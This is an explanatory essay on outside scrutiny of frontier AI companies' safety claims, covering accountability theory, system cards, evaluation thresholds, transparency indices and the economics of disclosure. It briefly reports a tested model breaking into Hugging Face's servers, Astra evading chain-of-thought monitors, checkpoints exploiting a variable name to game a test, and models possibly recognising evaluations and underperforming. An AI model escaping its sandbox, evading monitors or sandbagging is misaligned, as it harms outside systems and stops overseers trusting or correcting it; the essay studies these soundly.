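# Public scrutiny of AI companies' safety claims: journalists, disclosure and regulators

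## What accountability means, and what outsiders cannot see

The few companies that train the most capable AI models also run most of the safety tests on them, judge the results and decide how much to publish. At the end of June 2026, for example, the AI company Anthropic introduced a model called Claude Sonnet 5 and described its tests in *System Card: Claude Sonnet 5* (2026). Anthropic concluded that the model poses "very low alignment risk", meaning roughly that it expects little harm from the model acting against its developer's intentions, though it said the risk was higher than for earlier Sonnet models. People outside Anthropic can try the released model, but they did not watch the tests, so they have to decide how far to trust the company's account.

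Journalists, outside researchers, regulators, courts, legislators and sometimes the companies' own employees try to check AI companies' safety claims. People who call for more scrutiny usually say they want these companies to be accountable, but no one can tell whether a company is accountable without first defining the word.

### Accountability as a relationship

In ordinary political talk, "accountable" can mean open, fair, honest or well run. Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), wanted a meaning narrow enough to test, so he defined accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The forum is whoever the actor must answer to, such as a parliament, court, auditor or journalist. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can question the actor and judge that conduct, and the actor may face consequences.

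A press release fails this test because the company chooses to issue it, addresses it to nobody in particular and need not reply to anyone who reads it. A system card, the document in which an AI developer describes a new model's tests and safeguards, explains far more, but it is also addressed to the general public rather than to a body that can question the company about it. Whether the company is obliged to publish it is less clear. Bovens accepts that an actor can impose an obligation on itself, as when an organisation volunteers for an audit, so a public promise to publish safety documents may count. How much weight the promise carries depends on what happens when the company is late. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) reports that Google took a long time to publish the equivalent document for its Gemini 2.5 model, and that British lawmakers then scrutinised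 the company's record against its public commitments.

Scholars disagree about whether the definition of accountability should include consequences. Some hold that reporting and debate are enough. Bovens includes consequences because the possibility of a sanction, even if it is never used, distinguishes being held to account from providing information without commitment. He counts bad publicity and a ruined career as consequences, as well as fines. In his account, the forum that uncovers a failing need not be the body that punishes it. For example, an ombudsman exposes waste, and parliament then puts pressure on the minister. This last point matters for journalists, who cannot impose fines and would otherwise hardly qualify as a forum.

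Bovens wrote his definition with the institutions of the European Union in mind, and researchers have since applied it to AI. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for applications built on language models, uses it to distinguish accountability from transparency. Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, treats the AI system itself as the actor and finds that people often cannot question or sanction it. For safety claims, it is more useful to treat the company as the actor, because its staff chose the tests and its managers decided to release the system.

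The companies at issue are frontier developers, meaning companies that train models at or near the highest level of capability of the time. Their possible forums differ a good deal in what they can demand:

- Readers and customers can complain or take their business elsewhere, but the company owes them no answer.
- Regulators can require documents and impose penalties, as far as a statute gives them the power.
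- Courts can compel evidence, though only after someone has brought a case, and they ask whether the company broke the law, which is a different question from whether the model is safe.
- Investors can withhold money, and they care about safety mainly where it affects the value of the company.
- Legislators can hold hearings and change the rules for everyone.

An actor accountable to several forums faces several sets of criteria and may satisfy one while failing another. Bovens calls this the problem of many eyes. Forums face the problem of many hands, because outsiders can seldom work out who inside an organisation did what. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* that different research teams at OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, calculate different test scores and pass them to a central team for publication. A forum that doubts a score will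 usually have to address the company as a whole.

### The basic terms

An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or how it behaves, before or after release. Some evaluations measure skill, such as finding flaws in software, and others measure conduct, such as whether a model follows a restriction that prevents it from finishing its task.

Developers run the riskier tests in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to keep the model away from outside systems. Gold explains in *What went wrong* (2026) that they often remove the model's safety guardrails there to see everything it can do. A containment failure occurs when a model reaches systems that its developer meant to keep it from. In July 2026 a model that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

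A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangers it tests for and what it will do if a model reaches a set threshold. OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework, and Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy. An outside evaluator is an independent organisation that tests a developer's models or reviews its evidence. Examples include the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks.

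### One evaluation from design to published score

Before OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, it promised in *Path to Astra* to give details of its safety testing in the system card at launch. The entry on a test named Tacit Knowledge and Troubleshooting in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is a fairly typical example of what readers get.

The test addresses a concern in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework that the model could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological threat. OpenAI assumes that novices lack practical laboratory know-how more than they lack facts, so it tests the model for know-how. Readers can follow this reasoning and disagree with it, but they cannot see which tests staff discussed and never built.

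OpenAI wrote the 60 questions, each with four possible answers, with a partner, Gryphon Scientific, to cover things that people learn only by working in the field. It has never published them, for a sound reason: questions that circulate online can end up in the training data of later models, which may then recall the answers instead of working them out. But without seeing the questions, outsiders cannot judge whether they are hard, ambiguous or wrong.

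OpenAI compares the score with an expert baseline of 80%, which is what a group of experts scores when their most common answer to each question counts as the group's answer. OpenAI reports how many experts were behind the comparison for the three neighbouring tests in the card (36, 19 and 12), but not for this one.

Then staff run the model, the stage that outsiders can see least. They pick a checkpoint, which is a saved version of a model still in development, and decide how long it may reason, which tools it gets and how to grade its output. An engineer Forlini interviewed said that all of these choices were typically still changing in the last days before a launch. OpenAI keeps the transcripts of every run, including failed ones, and has versions of the model that the public never sees, including intermediate checkpoints and "helpful-only" models that do not refuse dangerous requests.

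Reading transcripts can show that a test result is unreliable. In a separate test on proteins, which OpenAI has retired, the model had to find the one working candidate among five without being told that only one worked. Staff who read the transcripts noticed that some intermediate checkpoints had inferred there was only one from the name of a variable in the test environment. The finished Astra scored 0.0% on the test. Nobody could have guessed the flaw from that score, and outsiders learned of it only because OpenAI chose to describe it.

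Astra scored 63.33% on the know-how test, equivalent to 38 out of 60 questions and well below the experts. But it had also refused to answer many of the questions, as OpenAI trains its models to do on dangerous subjects. OpenAI therefore published a second figure, 90% or 54 out of 60, which counts every refusal as a correct answer. SecureBio, which ran its own tests on Astra, excludes refusals from its scores. Leaving out the 16 refusals here would give 38 out of 44, about 86%. The model therefore scores below the experts under the first method and above them under the other two. Only OpenAI can say which questions Astra refused and whether the company's automatic detectors identified the refusals correctly.

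In this case OpenAI took the cautious reading and counted refusals as successes. That put Astra's scores above the expert level on three of the four tests in the group, and the company treated Astra as having "High" capability in biology, the level that calls for stronger safeguards. That decision is hard to fault, but the same staff would have been just as free to choose the generous reading if it had suited the launch.

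Published figures can also change. Forlini compared archived copies of OpenAI's launch announcement and found that Astra's reported hallucination rate, meaning how often it presents false statements as fact, was 4.2% at first, 2% a few hours later and 4.2% again the next day. OpenAI answered that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points depending on the checkpoint, the surrounding software and the run. That may well be right, but two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, pointed out to Forlini that the system card does not even give the number of items in the hallucination test. Without that number, readers cannot work out whether a change from 4.2% to 2% is larger than chance would produce.

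Outside evaluators see more than the public but much less than the company. SecureBio received versions of Astra before release, including one that does not refuse requests. The UK AI Security Institute studied how easily people could monitor the model, and reported that it could not complete part of the work because testing time was limited. Such limits are common, according to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026), which found that evaluators often get days rather than weeks and can usually only send a model questions and read its answers, not examine its inner workings.

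Testing the released product makes up for only part of this. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (2026) covers one model in two forms. Fable, the form for general use, has additional safeguards that stop it from performing certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity, so a member of the public who tests it on those subjects is largely testing the safeguards. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) expect such gaps to widen as developers keep some systems for internal use and withhold details that could help criminals. They add that public information rarely allows a reader to tell whether a company has softened or left out its negative findings. Several of them work for organisations that carry out outside assessments and so have a stake in the remedy they propose, more auditing, but the companies' own documents also show the gaps.

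### Why transparency is not enough

Transparency means that information is available. Accountability, as Bovens defines it, also requires someone who can use that information to question the actor and bring about consequences. He regards transparency as only a precondition for accountability, though a very important one.

Ananny and Crawford (2018), in *Seeing without knowing*, go further and challenge the assumption that anyone who can see inside a system can govern it. They wrote about algorithms in general, but several of their ten objections apply to frontier developers with little adjustment. Shaming through disclosure works only on those whom exposure can hurt. Disclosure also leaves individuals to find the information, interpret it and decide what matters. It can hide important information among the rest, intentionally or not. For example, the system card for Fable and Mythos 5.1 runs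 to more than 200 pages, and one regular reviewer of these documents now concentrates on what has changed since the last one (*Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, 2026). Finally, any disclosure describes a system at one moment, while the system keeps changing.

Public rankings support the point about shame. Researchers at Stanford and other universities have graded AI companies on openness since 2023, but a low grade carries no penalty. Stanford HAI reported an average of 40 points out of 100 for 2025, down from 58 a year earlier. The two averages are not strictly comparable, because the researchers had revised their criteria and added new companies. Still, many of the subjects companies disclosed least about, such as training data, had been opaque for three years running.

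OpenAI was candid about a safety problem when it launched Astra, but the disclosure gave readers no say in the release. Developers watch for misbehaviour partly by reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Near the top of the system card, OpenAI said this had become less reliable because Astra's reasoning contained less evidence of misbehaviour than its predecessor's, and Astra could sometimes evade monitors when testers told it to try. OpenAI argued that Astra still respected restrictions better than the earlier model, promised not to accept further decline beyond a certain limit, and released the model the same day. The decision may have been correct, but readers who found the argument weak had no procedure for contesting it, and OpenAI did not have to persuade them before going ahead.

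Accountability can also exist with very little transparency. A financial auditor reads confidential accounts and publishes a short opinion. Brundage and colleagues want similar audits for AI, in which auditors study non-public evidence and report conclusions that others can rely on. The public would see little of the evidence and would have to trust the auditor instead of the company, which is an improvement only if the auditor is independent and has had enough access.

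### How safety information becomes public

Outsiders learn about the safety of a frontier developer's models in several ways. The developer publishes system cards, safety frameworks and risk reports (written arguments about how much danger its models pose). It also issues announcements, which most people encounter as news stories. Reporters investigate independently, sometimes with leaked documents or help from a whistleblower, an insider who reports wrongdoing or danger to an authority or the public. Outside evaluators publish findings, although the developer often has a say in the scope and timing of their work. An organisation harmed by a containment failure can give its own account. Some laws require developers to report serious incidents to the authorities, and lawsuits, investor filings and legislative hearings can reveal documents and testimony that a company would not have volunteered.

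## What companies publish about their own safety tests

Frontier developers describe their safety work mainly in safety frameworks, system cards and risk reports. The framework sets the thresholds, each system card reports how one new model did against them, and a risk report covers all of a company's models. Company staff write all three and can change them after publication, although laws in California and the European Union now require some of the content.

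### The documents and who can change them

A safety framework consists mainly of definitions. OpenAI rates a model "Critical" in biology if it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could complete the full engineering cycle without a human. Anthropic's comparable threshold, CB-2, covers a model that could replace one of the few world-leading specialists a well-funded weapons team would otherwise need to recruit. Neither definition contains a number, so each company's staff have to decide which test results would meet it.

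A company can also rewrite its framework. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy with version 3.0. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) objected that the change broke promises that people had relied on when making important decisions. He reads the new version as a plan of action rather than a set of commitments, because Anthropic can change it at any time. He expects the most important parts to be the regular risk reports, a published roadmap of safety work, and the points at which senior executives and the board can veto a major advance.

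AI companies publish a system card when they release a model. The card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 covers subjects from biological weapons to the model's apparent welfare, and Anthropic ran most of the tests itself. Companies often correct these documents after publication. OpenAI revised the Astra card on three days in September 2026. On the 9th it removed a chart and added a warning that finding no failures in its conduct tests does not show that the model is reliable in other settings. On the 22nd it corrected scores from a health test that staff had configured wrongly. Anthropic also corrected its June 2026 card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, where some figures had the wrong model's name.

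Both companies list such corrections at the front of the document, where a careful reader can find them, but anyone who formed a view on launch day has to come back to see them.

Anthropic piloted its risk report in October 2025. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Bowman, Wagner and colleagues concluded that the company's deployed models posed a very low but not fully negligible risk of contributing to a catastrophe through their own actions. Anthropic published the pilot with a review by its own staff and another by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. It now publishes a risk report every three to six months. The 14 August 2026 edition is 186 pages long, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), and covers the company's models up to mid-July.

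Between risk reports, Anthropic uses each system card to explain how the new model changes the latest report, so readers need both documents to follow the argument. Mowshowitz likes this arrangement, but in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) he worries that the company can keep using an argument long after it has stopped being credible if it dismisses each change as marginal.

Anthropic redacts the reports it releases to the public. In its report on an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, the company said it removes material that would make misuse more likely, and commercially sensitive material when the public benefit does not justify publishing it. An internal Stress-Testing Team receives the redacted passages. Anthropic also withheld the title of one appendix from the contents list of the February 2026 report.

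Even so, the August report contained facts that nobody could have discovered by testing a released model. Most of the press coverage led with Anthropic's estimate of the risk from misaligned models, which the company had raised from "very low" to "low". The Next Web considered another disclosure more serious, in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. For eleven months, until April 2026, the filters that should stop Anthropic's models from helping anyone build a biological weapon did not run on contractors' conversations. Mowshowitz, who had been sceptical of risk reports, changed his mind. He wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic had revealed alarming things it did not have to disclose, though he was assuming that it had not silently left out the worst. He notes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that METR questioned the report's method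 but agreed that the risk was low.

### Tracing one claim

In the Astra system card, OpenAI concludes that the model does not need to be treated as Critical in biology. This conclusion allowed OpenAI to keep the safeguards for the lower "High" level instead of adding more.

OpenAI starts from the hypothesis that anyone trying to create a new biological threat faces several important obstacles, including coming up with creative ideas and designing a new pathogen. It then tests the design step using biological systems that pose little danger, and compares each score with a threshold set in advance.

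One test, developed by the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics, concerns adeno-associated viruses, harmless viruses that scientists use to carry DNA into cells for gene therapy. Changes to the virus's protein shell affect how well it packages its DNA. Astra received 5,000 variants of the shell with their laboratory results and had to predict the results for 1,100 others. OpenAI measured how closely Astra's ranking matched the true ranking, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relationship. ESM-2, a protein model that anyone can download, scores 0.288 with a simple method. Astra scored 0.528, below OpenAI's mark of 0.600 and almost the same as its predecessor's 0.529.

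Three newer tests had the same result by wider margins. Where OpenAI also tested a helpful-only version of Astra, the table shows the better score.

| What Astra had to predict | OpenAI's mark | Astra's best score |
|---|---|---|
| How well altered virus shells package DNA | 0.600 | 0.528 |
| How single changes affect a human protein, SHP2 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Which bat coronaviruses enter cells carrying which animals' receptors | 0.75 | 0.45 |
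| Which mutations appear as a bacterial virus evolves (lower is better) | 9.40 | 12.58 |

Readers can easily check the last step of this argument, since every score falls on the safe side of its threshold. They can also read the definition of Critical and decide whether they agree with it. They cannot repeat the virus-shell test or reproduce the ESM-2 figure, even though ESM-2 is public, because the card does not include the sequences.

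The 0.600 mark is harder to assess than the score. OpenAI says it chose the mark on the advice of internal and external experts and uses it "preliminarily". It does not explain why a model that scored 0.600 would give a weapons expert dangerous help while one that scored 0.528 would not. For the other tests, it drew on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. It says that setting a mark is difficult for all three tests, and it expects to change its methods and marks as it learns more. OpenAI is candid about the state of the science, but readers have to rely on its judgement about where to set the marks, which is the part of the argument that most needs support.

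All four tests concern design, so none measures creative ideas, which OpenAI itself named as an obstacle. OpenAI also never had to say how many thresholds a model must meet to count as Critical, because Astra met none.

The card also contains results from SecureBio, the outside evaluator. Both versions of Astra that took its protein-design task were the first models to produce designable proteins within the limits on time and computing power. OpenAI does not explain how it weighed this result when it decided on the Critical level. Its conclusion is still plausible, given how far Astra fell short on the three newer tests and how little it improved on the older one. However, a reader who doubted the conclusion could recalculate very little of it.

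Anthropic similarly concluded that Mythos 5.1 had not reached CB-2, although the model passed the marks on both relevant tests. Dyno Therapeutics again supplied a virus-shell test, but this version gave the model no labelled examples of the shells it had to judge. To pass, the model had to beat a simple use of ESM-2 by reasoning alone. The second test involved predicting and designing RNA sequences, and the model scored above the 75th percentile of 57 skilled human participants.

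Anthropic reasons that these marks are only early indicators. A model that cannot pass them is unlikely to replace a leading specialist, but a model that passes may not be able to either. Anthropic therefore relied on experts who tried to plan catastrophic scenarios with the model's help and rated its contribution from 0 to 4. The biologists' median rating was 2, which means the model saves an expert meaningful time. Reviewers found that it rarely produced new ideas, that its plans were over-optimistic, and that it made errors only a specialist would catch, some by a factor of ten or more.

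The argument depends mostly on those weaknesses, and Anthropic discloses a problem with the evidence for them. The testers generally used an earlier, helpful-only version of the model, and Anthropic suspects that the weaknesses are more pronounced in that version than in the released one. The company says that it has seen similar weaknesses in the released model and that the mismatch modestly reduces its confidence. Readers can see the rating scale and the median, but not how much better the experts would have rated the released model.

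### Do the results support the conclusions?

In 2025 Zach Stein-Perlman examined reports by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in AI Lab Watch's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*. He complained that the companies published results, many of which looked strong, and then declared the models safe enough without explaining why. He did not accuse them of inventing results.

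OpenAI reported four biology tests of its model o3. The model did so well on one that OpenAI said the test was becoming too easy to distinguish between strong models. On the other three, it matched or beat human experts. OpenAI nevertheless judged that its models were only "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known threats, and did not say what result would have shown that they had reached that point. Google DeepMind published Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores on six multiple-choice tests without comparing them with human performance. Anthropic said that Claude Sonnet 4 remained below its thresholds of concern and repeatedly noted that the model was weaker than Claude Opus 4. As Stein-Perlman observed, a model can still be unsafe if it is weaker than one that might be dangerous.

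Some of the reports on hacking ability were even vaguer. Anthropic said only that Opus 4's results on a set of three simulated networks were "generally higher" than those of an earlier model, which had already passed two of them. Stein-Perlman was less critical of Google DeepMind because he thought its scores were low enough to suggest that its models lacked dangerous hacking skills, though the company had not said what its thresholds were.

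He also argued that companies underestimate their models through poor elicitation, the work of getting a model to perform as well as it can. A tester who withholds a useful tool or allows only one attempt may record a low score that a determined user would easily beat. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on a test of AI research skill, then recalculated it as about 0.72 after allowing for several attempts. When outside researchers repeated some of Meta's hacking tests with better methods, the result on one set of tests rose from 5% to 100%. Meta's conclusion that its model was not dangerous turned out to be right, but its tests could not have established that.

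Stein-Perlman admitted that he had picked these examples because they were striking, so they show that serious underestimates happen but not how common they are. Public information did not allow a systematic comparison, which was part of his complaint. He also accepted that there might be good reasons for some of the unexplained choices.

Anthropic says in its system cards that it is hard to know with full confidence whether a model has passed the lower of its two biology thresholds, so it treats its most capable models as though they had and adds filters, access controls and security measures. OpenAI's system cards describe a similar approach to its High level. Once these safeguards are in place, it matters much less whether the company can prove that a model falls short of the threshold. This answers most of the objection about known weapons. It does not help with the upper thresholds,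 CB-2 and Critical, because both companies still argue that their models fall short of those.

Anthropic also argues that a score cannot settle how dangerous a model is, so expert judgement is unavoidable. Its automated tests are short and focus on particular skills, so they may miss a general improvement that makes biological research more productive, or the difficulties of working with a model in a real laboratory. This position is reasonable, and pretending that a single number measured the danger would be worse. But outsiders can repeat a calculation more easily than a judgement, so a company that relies on judgement has a greater duty to explain how it reached its view.

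Some of the faults Stein-Perlman described are much less visible in the 2026 documents. In the Astra card, OpenAI gives a threshold for every biology test and explains, if only briefly, where it came from. When Astra passed three of the four thresholds for the High level, OpenAI treated it as High, a step Stein-Perlman thought the company had avoided with o3. OpenAI also concluded that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, which obliged it to restrict the model even inside the company. Elicitation looks better as well. Anthropic gave its model eight attempts at the virus-shell task, with up to 24 hours for each, and OpenAI reported results on one reverse-engineering test for both a single attempt and four attempts.

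It is still often unclear what would change the company's mind. Mowshowitz, reviewing Anthropic's November 2026 system card in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed that Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2, but he could not tell what higher score would have triggered the threshold. He had the same difficulty with hacking. In his view, Anthropic gathers a great deal of data and then decides by feel, usually well. His verdict is friendlier than Stein-Perlman's, but both found the same explanation missing.

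Anthropic does use a number for one threshold. Its policy applies stricter treatment if AI doubles the pace of the company's AI research. In the November card, Anthropic said it did not believe use of Mythos 5.2 had done so. Mowshowitz pointed to an estimate of 1.88 times, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.62 to 2.28, and argued that nobody could confidently rule out a doubling on that evidence. The day after the release, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. The policy covers acceleration that the company either observes or expects, so the two statements do not strictly contradict each other. Using a number made the argument more productive because an outsider could identify the exact point of disagreement, which is seldom possible with CB-2.

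Tests of a model's conduct face an extra difficulty because a model that recognises a test may behave better during it. Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, argues that these assessments are less reliable than developers' system cards and risk reports suggest. It says models are probably aware that they are being evaluated and could deliberately underperform on tests of their ability to act covertly. OpenAI concedes part of this point in its 9 September correction to the Astra card, where it tells readers to weigh the absence of failures against signs that the model knew about the tests.

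### Scoring companies on what they disclose

Reading one system card closely takes days, and few people will do it for every company. Public scorecards are a quicker alternative. The best established is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, the university-run ranking of companies whose average score fell from 58 points in 2024 to 40 in 2025. A foundation model is a large, general-purpose model that other products can run on.

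The index has 100 indicators and scores companies out of 100 points. Each indicator has a definition, notes on what would satisfy it and an example of a good disclosure. The indicators fall into three groups. The first covers what goes into a model, such as training data and computing power. The second covers the model itself, including its risks and how the company tested for them. The third covers how people use the model and the effects of that use.

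For *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) contacted 23 companies and scored 13. They asked each company to submit a report on its own practices. The team searched for public information on six that did not, including Anthropic and xAI, the developer of the chatbot Grok. An AI agent helped with the search, and a person reviewed its findings. After scoring, the researchers discussed the results with the companies. Klyman took a job at Google that October, after the team had finalized the scores, and the paper discloses the move.

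The average score in December 2025 was close to the 37 points recorded in 2023, the index's first year. IBM scored 95, the highest mark in the index's history. xAI and Midjourney, which makes an image generator, came last with 14 each. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI finished in the middle group, whose average was 36. Wan and colleagues suspect that large companies want to avoid an embarrassing score but gain little from a very good one. The three highest-scoring companies sell mainly to businesses, which may ask more questions before they buy.

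The researchers found that companies tend to publish safety test results but withhold the details that would let others judge them. Many gave outsiders too little information to reproduce a test, and only some let outside evaluators examine a model before release. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions, so readers cannot tell whether a model scored well because it had seen the questions in training.

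Part of the fall since 2024 reflects changes in the index rather than greater secrecy. When the researchers revised the indicators, they raised the standard for several disclosures to make sure the information was useful, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). The four companies scored for the first time (DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI and Midjourney) averaged 21.5. Without them the 2025 average would be about 49, so roughly half of the apparent fall comes from the choice of companies. The stricter indicators explain some unknown part of the rest.

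Some of the decline is real, however. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, told the researchers in 2024 how much computing power and energy it had used to train its model, but did not in 2025. According to Stanford CRFM, 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit a report in 2025, down from 74% the year before.

The 2024 edition provides the best evidence that scoring can change what companies do. In 2023 the researchers used only public information. In 2024 they asked the companies to supply what was missing, and each company that appeared in both editions disclosed something new. On average, developers released new information on 16.6 of the 100 indicators. Some also set up internal procedures for preparing their reports.

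These disclosures were fairly easy to make, though. Most concerned computing power, the enforcement of usage policies and the human labour behind training data, where several companies stated that they had used none. Disclosing a dangerous test result, or a flaw in a test, is harder for a company. The improvement also depended on researchers asking companies directly for reports, and it weakened when fewer companies agreed. So scoring seems to affect behaviour while a company is willing to cooperate, but a company that loses interest can decline the next request and accept a lower mark.

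The index also awards points for disclosure regardless of what a company discloses. A developer could earn a point by clearly describing a weak safety test and would earn nothing for an excellent test it kept secret. At least 34 of the indicators concern data, computing power and other inputs, so IBM's score of 95 is not evidence that its models are safer than Anthropic's.

Narrower standards bear more directly on whether a safety claim holds up. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared recent system cards with STREAM, a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, and urged developers to disclose more where reporting remained limited. A company does well on such a comparison by describing its dangerous-capability tests fully, and gets no credit for openness about its energy use. *Audit Cards* (2025), which focuses on the people who carry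 out tests, found that most evaluation reports left out the evaluators' backgrounds, conflicts of interest and access to the model. OpenAI does describe SecureBio's access in the Astra card, including which versions SecureBio received and that OpenAI had switched off its usual filters for the capability tests.

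## Why companies publish some results and withhold others

In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its biological-weapons filters had not run on contractors' conversations. Mowshowitz thought it could have withheld this. Most developers publish much less. Wan and colleagues found that only four of the 13 companies they scored in 2025 both tested for risks before release and reported the results at launch. Economists have studied such choices since about 1980, usually in cases where a seller knows more about a product than the buyer. Their work helps explain when a company will volunteer a bad result and when it can safely withhold one.

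### When silence counts as bad news

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) describes a seller of closed boxes that hold up to 100 apples each. The buyer knows that the seller has counted the apples and cannot lie, because anyone can count them later. But the seller may be vague or say nothing. If the seller promises "at least six", the buyer should conclude that there are exactly six, since a seller with seven would have said "at least seven" and got a better price. If the seller says nothing, the buyer should assume that the box is empty.

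The same reasoning applies to safety scores. Suppose every company has run a safety test, every score between 0 and 1 is equally likely, and a higher score means a safer product. Each company wants outsiders to think as well of it as possible.

1. If nobody publishes, outsiders put every company at the average, 0.5.
2. Companies that scored above 0.5 are better off publishing, so they do.
3. Outsiders now know that the silent companies scored below 0.5, and lower their estimate to 0.25.
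4. Companies that scored between 0.25 and 0.5 now publish as well, the estimate for the rest falls to 0.125, and so on.

This continues until every company except one with a score of 0 has a reason to publish. Economists call the result "unraveling". Milgrom (1981) proved it in *Good News and Bad News* for a salesman who knows many separate facts about a product. The buyer assumes that anything the salesman withholds is unfavourable, so the salesman does best by disclosing everything that matters to the purchase.

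Grossman concluded that if disclosure costs nothing, buyers are better off without a law requiring it. He thought broad disclosure laws could even do harm, because a seller who fears being sued over an omission will publish so much that buyers struggle to find what matters. He urged extreme caution about this conclusion, since the result fails once disclosure is costly. He conceded in a footnote that such a law appears useful when buyers have no idea what to ask. People outside an AI company are often in that position, and few of them would have thought to ask Anthropic, for example, whether its filters covered contractors.

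### When a company may have nothing to report

Unraveling depends on outsiders knowing that the company has a result. Milgrom assumed that the buyer can detect any concealment, and left the case where the buyer can't to later work. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information even when publishing it would not hurt the business. His best-known answer is that managers sometimes have no information and can't prove that they have none, so outsiders can't tell when a silent manager is hiding bad news.

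To see how much this lets a company hide, suppose it has no result with probability q, perhaps because the test broke down or staff never ran it. Outsiders know q, but not whether this company has a result. If it has one, it publishes the score if it is above some threshold T and withholds it otherwise.

A silent company has no result with probability q, and outsiders would then expect an average score of 1/2. With probability (1 − q)T it has a result and is hiding it, and those hidden scores average T/2. Weighting the two averages by their probabilities gives the outsiders' estimate of a silent company:

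[q × 1/2 + (1 − q)T × T/2] ÷ [q + (1 − q)T]

A company that scored exactly T must gain nothing either way. If silence earned it a better estimate than T, it would hide the score, and if silence earned it a worse one, it would publish. The estimate must therefore equal T. Setting them equal and multiplying out gives:

2qT + 2(1 − q)T² = q + (1 − q)T²

This simplifies to T² = q(1 − T)². Taking the positive square root gives T = √q(1 − T), and therefore:

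T = √q ÷ (1 + √q)

| Chance that the company has no result | It hides scores below | Chance that a silent company is hiding a score |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1/3 | 50% |
| 4% | 1/6 | 80% |
| 1% | 1/11 | 90% |

Even when outsiders are 96% sure that a company has a score, the company does better by withholding the worst sixth of possible scores than by publishing them. The threshold below which it withholds falls slowly as outsiders become more certain, because it depends on the square root of q, the probability they assign to the company having no score.

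The main point holds even if scores are not uniformly distributed. *With a Grain of Salt* (2023) restates the general result that the disclosure threshold falls as the company becomes more likely to have information. It adds that outside news can affect managers' ability to pretend they know nothing, even when the news may be false. A reporter who establishes that a company ran a test therefore makes it harder for the company to pretend it has no score, even if the reporter never learns the score.

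In practice, a company's silence is at least as ambiguous as in Dye's model. *Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of the world's largest companies, found that most publicly acknowledge no AI risks. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether a silent company manages its risks well or not at all. *The AI Risk Observatory* (2026), which analysed annual reports, suggests that companies that disclose little may not have recognised the risk, may have decided not to mention it, or may not yet use AI in a way that matters to their business.

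A public record that a test took place would remove much of this ambiguity. For any company on the record, q is zero, so the threshold is also zero and unraveling resumes, even if no one orders the company to publish its score. The record has to be compulsory or come from a third party, because a company with a poor score would leave itself off a voluntary one.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) describes a contract that would work this way. An outside evaluator reviews the developer's evidence, and the developer can block publication of the findings but must still make the review's purpose and dates public. The paper's objection is that an announcement without findings gives outsiders no information about what the evaluators found. That is true of the announcement alone, but if the developer then blocked the findings, readers would have good reason to suspect they were bad. They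 would have less reason if there were an innocent explanation, such as that the findings could help criminals.

### Where AI departs from the theory

Outsiders can repeat few of a frontier developer's safety tests. Grossman suggested that when a product's quality is hard to check, the seller can offer a warranty against something easy to observe, such as a car breaking down. Buyers then suspect any seller who offers less than full cover. Warranties are little help with the worst AI risks, because the victims may not be customers and no company could pay for a catastrophe. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) applies Grossman's and Milgrom's work to the answers that AI systems give their users, and argues that AI firms have an incentive to maximise the cues of trustworthiness instead of trustworthiness itself. The same worry applies to safety reports, which can look thorough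 even if the tests were poor.

In the worked example, everyone agrees that 0.8 is better than 0.4. But a high score on a difficult biology test may please investors, who see a capable product, and alarm a regulator. A low score may mean that the AI model is safe or that the testers failed to elicit what it can do. When audiences disagree about which results are bad, they will also disagree about what a missing result means.

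Companies can also choose among many results. Milgrom considered a buyer who can absorb only a few facts. The seller reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst of those reported. This assumption protects the buyer only if they know how many facts there are. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks AI models by users' votes, let a small group of companies test several versions privately and publish only the score of the one they preferred. In a simulation, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points. The rankings measure general performance, not safety, but a developer can be just as selective with safety tests if nobody outside the company knows how many it ran.

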